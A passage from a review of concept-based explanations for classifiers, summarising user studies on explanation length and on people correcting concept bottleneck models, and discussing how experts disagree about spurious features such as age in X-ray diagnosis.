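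Participants then chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, after seeing how often explanations of each length matched the model's answers. Of the five options, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. This limit reflects people's preferences more than their abilities. Recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8, and the researchers did not test it beyond 32. They also note that developers debugging a model may accept longer explanations.

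Many methods exceed this limit. Koh and colleagues' bird models, for instance, use 112 concepts. A shorter list is easier to read, but it could leave out a concept such as a hospital tag.

### Correcting the model's concepts

Even six concepts can be too many for people to check reliably. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 people to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each participant classified ten items, eight that the model got right and two it got wrong. The table shows how often participants were right.

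| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The model alone was right 80% of the time, so people with access to its concepts did only slightly better than they would have by always accepting its answer. Their advantage over people who saw only the answer was not statistically significant.

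The concepts helped more with the emails that the model got wrong. People who could see the concepts but not change them were right on 68% of these emails, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. There was no significant difference of this kind for the sparrows.

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did so. In the sparrow task, participants changed only 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong, although the researchers had chosen photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible. They also changed 5% of those it had got right. Participants who changed at least one concept gave the right answer for 86% of the sparrows, significantly more than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. Motivation may explain some of this difference, since these participants had chosen to make the extra effort.

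Changing a model's concepts may not make experts more accurate. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave 12 dermatology clinicians a concept bottleneck model as a second opinion on ten skin images. The seven who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who did not.

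The clinicians agreed with the model's first answer on 66% of the images where they changed a concept and 82% of the images where they changed none. The model was right on 70% of the images, and Furby and colleagues conclude that clinicians trusted it too much when they left its concepts alone. But clinicians may have changed concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the model, which would produce the same pattern.

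Both studies measured whether people catch individual errors. To discover a shortcut, a clinician would also have to notice that the errors have a common cause, such as a ruler in the picture.

### Who decides that a concept is irrelevant

Someone who understands an explanation still has to decide whether the model should use the concept. Marks and colleagues decided this themselves when they sorted SHIFT's features, while Enouen and Galhotra left it to students, who often disagreed about which concepts to delete. Pahde and colleagues recommend asking domain experts, because unusual model behaviour may reflect a valid clinical sign that the model rarely needs.

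Canizales and colleagues used a language model to decide which concepts in each explanation were valid, then calculated the proportion that were. One of their explanations for ships consists of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". If only "boat" counts as valid, the explanation scores 25%. If "wreck" and "sea" also count, it scores 75%, even though the image classifier is the same.

Canizales and colleagues regarded water as spurious for ships, whereas Dreyer and colleagues accepted "open water view" as a valid concept for a pier. Either judgement can be reasonable, depending on what the model is for. Water is useful evidence for sorting holiday photographs, but a model that has to find ships in dry dock should not rely on it.

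Experts can disagree in the same way about age in a medical diagnosis. Suppose a lung disease affects 30% of a hospital's older patients and 10% of its younger ones, and the two groups are equally large. A certain shadow on the X-ray is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. For patients with the shadow, the odds of disease are

older: (0.3 / 0.7) × 3 ≈ 1.29, a probability of 56%

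younger: (0.1 / 0.9) × 3 ≈ 0.33, a probability of 25%

A model that estimates age from the X-ray and reports disease when the probability is above 50% will report it for the older patient but not for the younger one. An epidemiologist could defend this because the older patient is more likely to be ill. A radiologist could object that the model should report only what the lungs show, because the doctor already knows the patient's age and may count it twice. If the doctor believes that the model's estimate of 56% is based on the hospital's average rate of 20%, she will adjust it upwards for the older patient's age and arrive at 69%.

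Suppose an audit attributes 5% of the variation in a model's output to a hospital tag and 20% to age. An epidemiologist who considers only the tag spurious would conclude that spurious features account for 5% of the variation, while a radiologist who considers both features spurious would say 25%.

The epidemiologist and the radiologist would also disagree about removing age from the model. Without age, the model would give both patients a 43% probability of disease and report no disease in either. Among 100 older patients with the shadow, it would miss all 56 who are ill. The epidemiologist would see this as serious damage. The radiologist could reply that the model should report the 43% instead of a yes or no, since a doctor who then adjusts correctly for age would arrive at 56% for an older patient.

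The purpose of the model can settle some of these disagreements. Rane and colleagues treated sex as a shortcut in their binge-drinking model because they wanted to know whether drinking leaves a trace in the brain. If they had only wanted to predict who drinks heavily, sex would have been legitimate evidence.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes a way to build expert judgement into the explanation, using a causal model of how the concepts influence one another. Experts can remove a link between two concepts if they consider it spurious. However, the causal model is usually also based on data, so it can pick up the same spurious correlations as the model it explains.

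According to the paper, age can also be hard to separate from other concepts. If a person is close to the model's boundary for "old", an edit intended to change something else may make them look slightly older. The prediction may then change because of age, and the explanation will identify the wrong concept as the cause. If an audit tests and reports age separately, the epidemiologist and the radiologist can at least draw their own conclusions from the same result.
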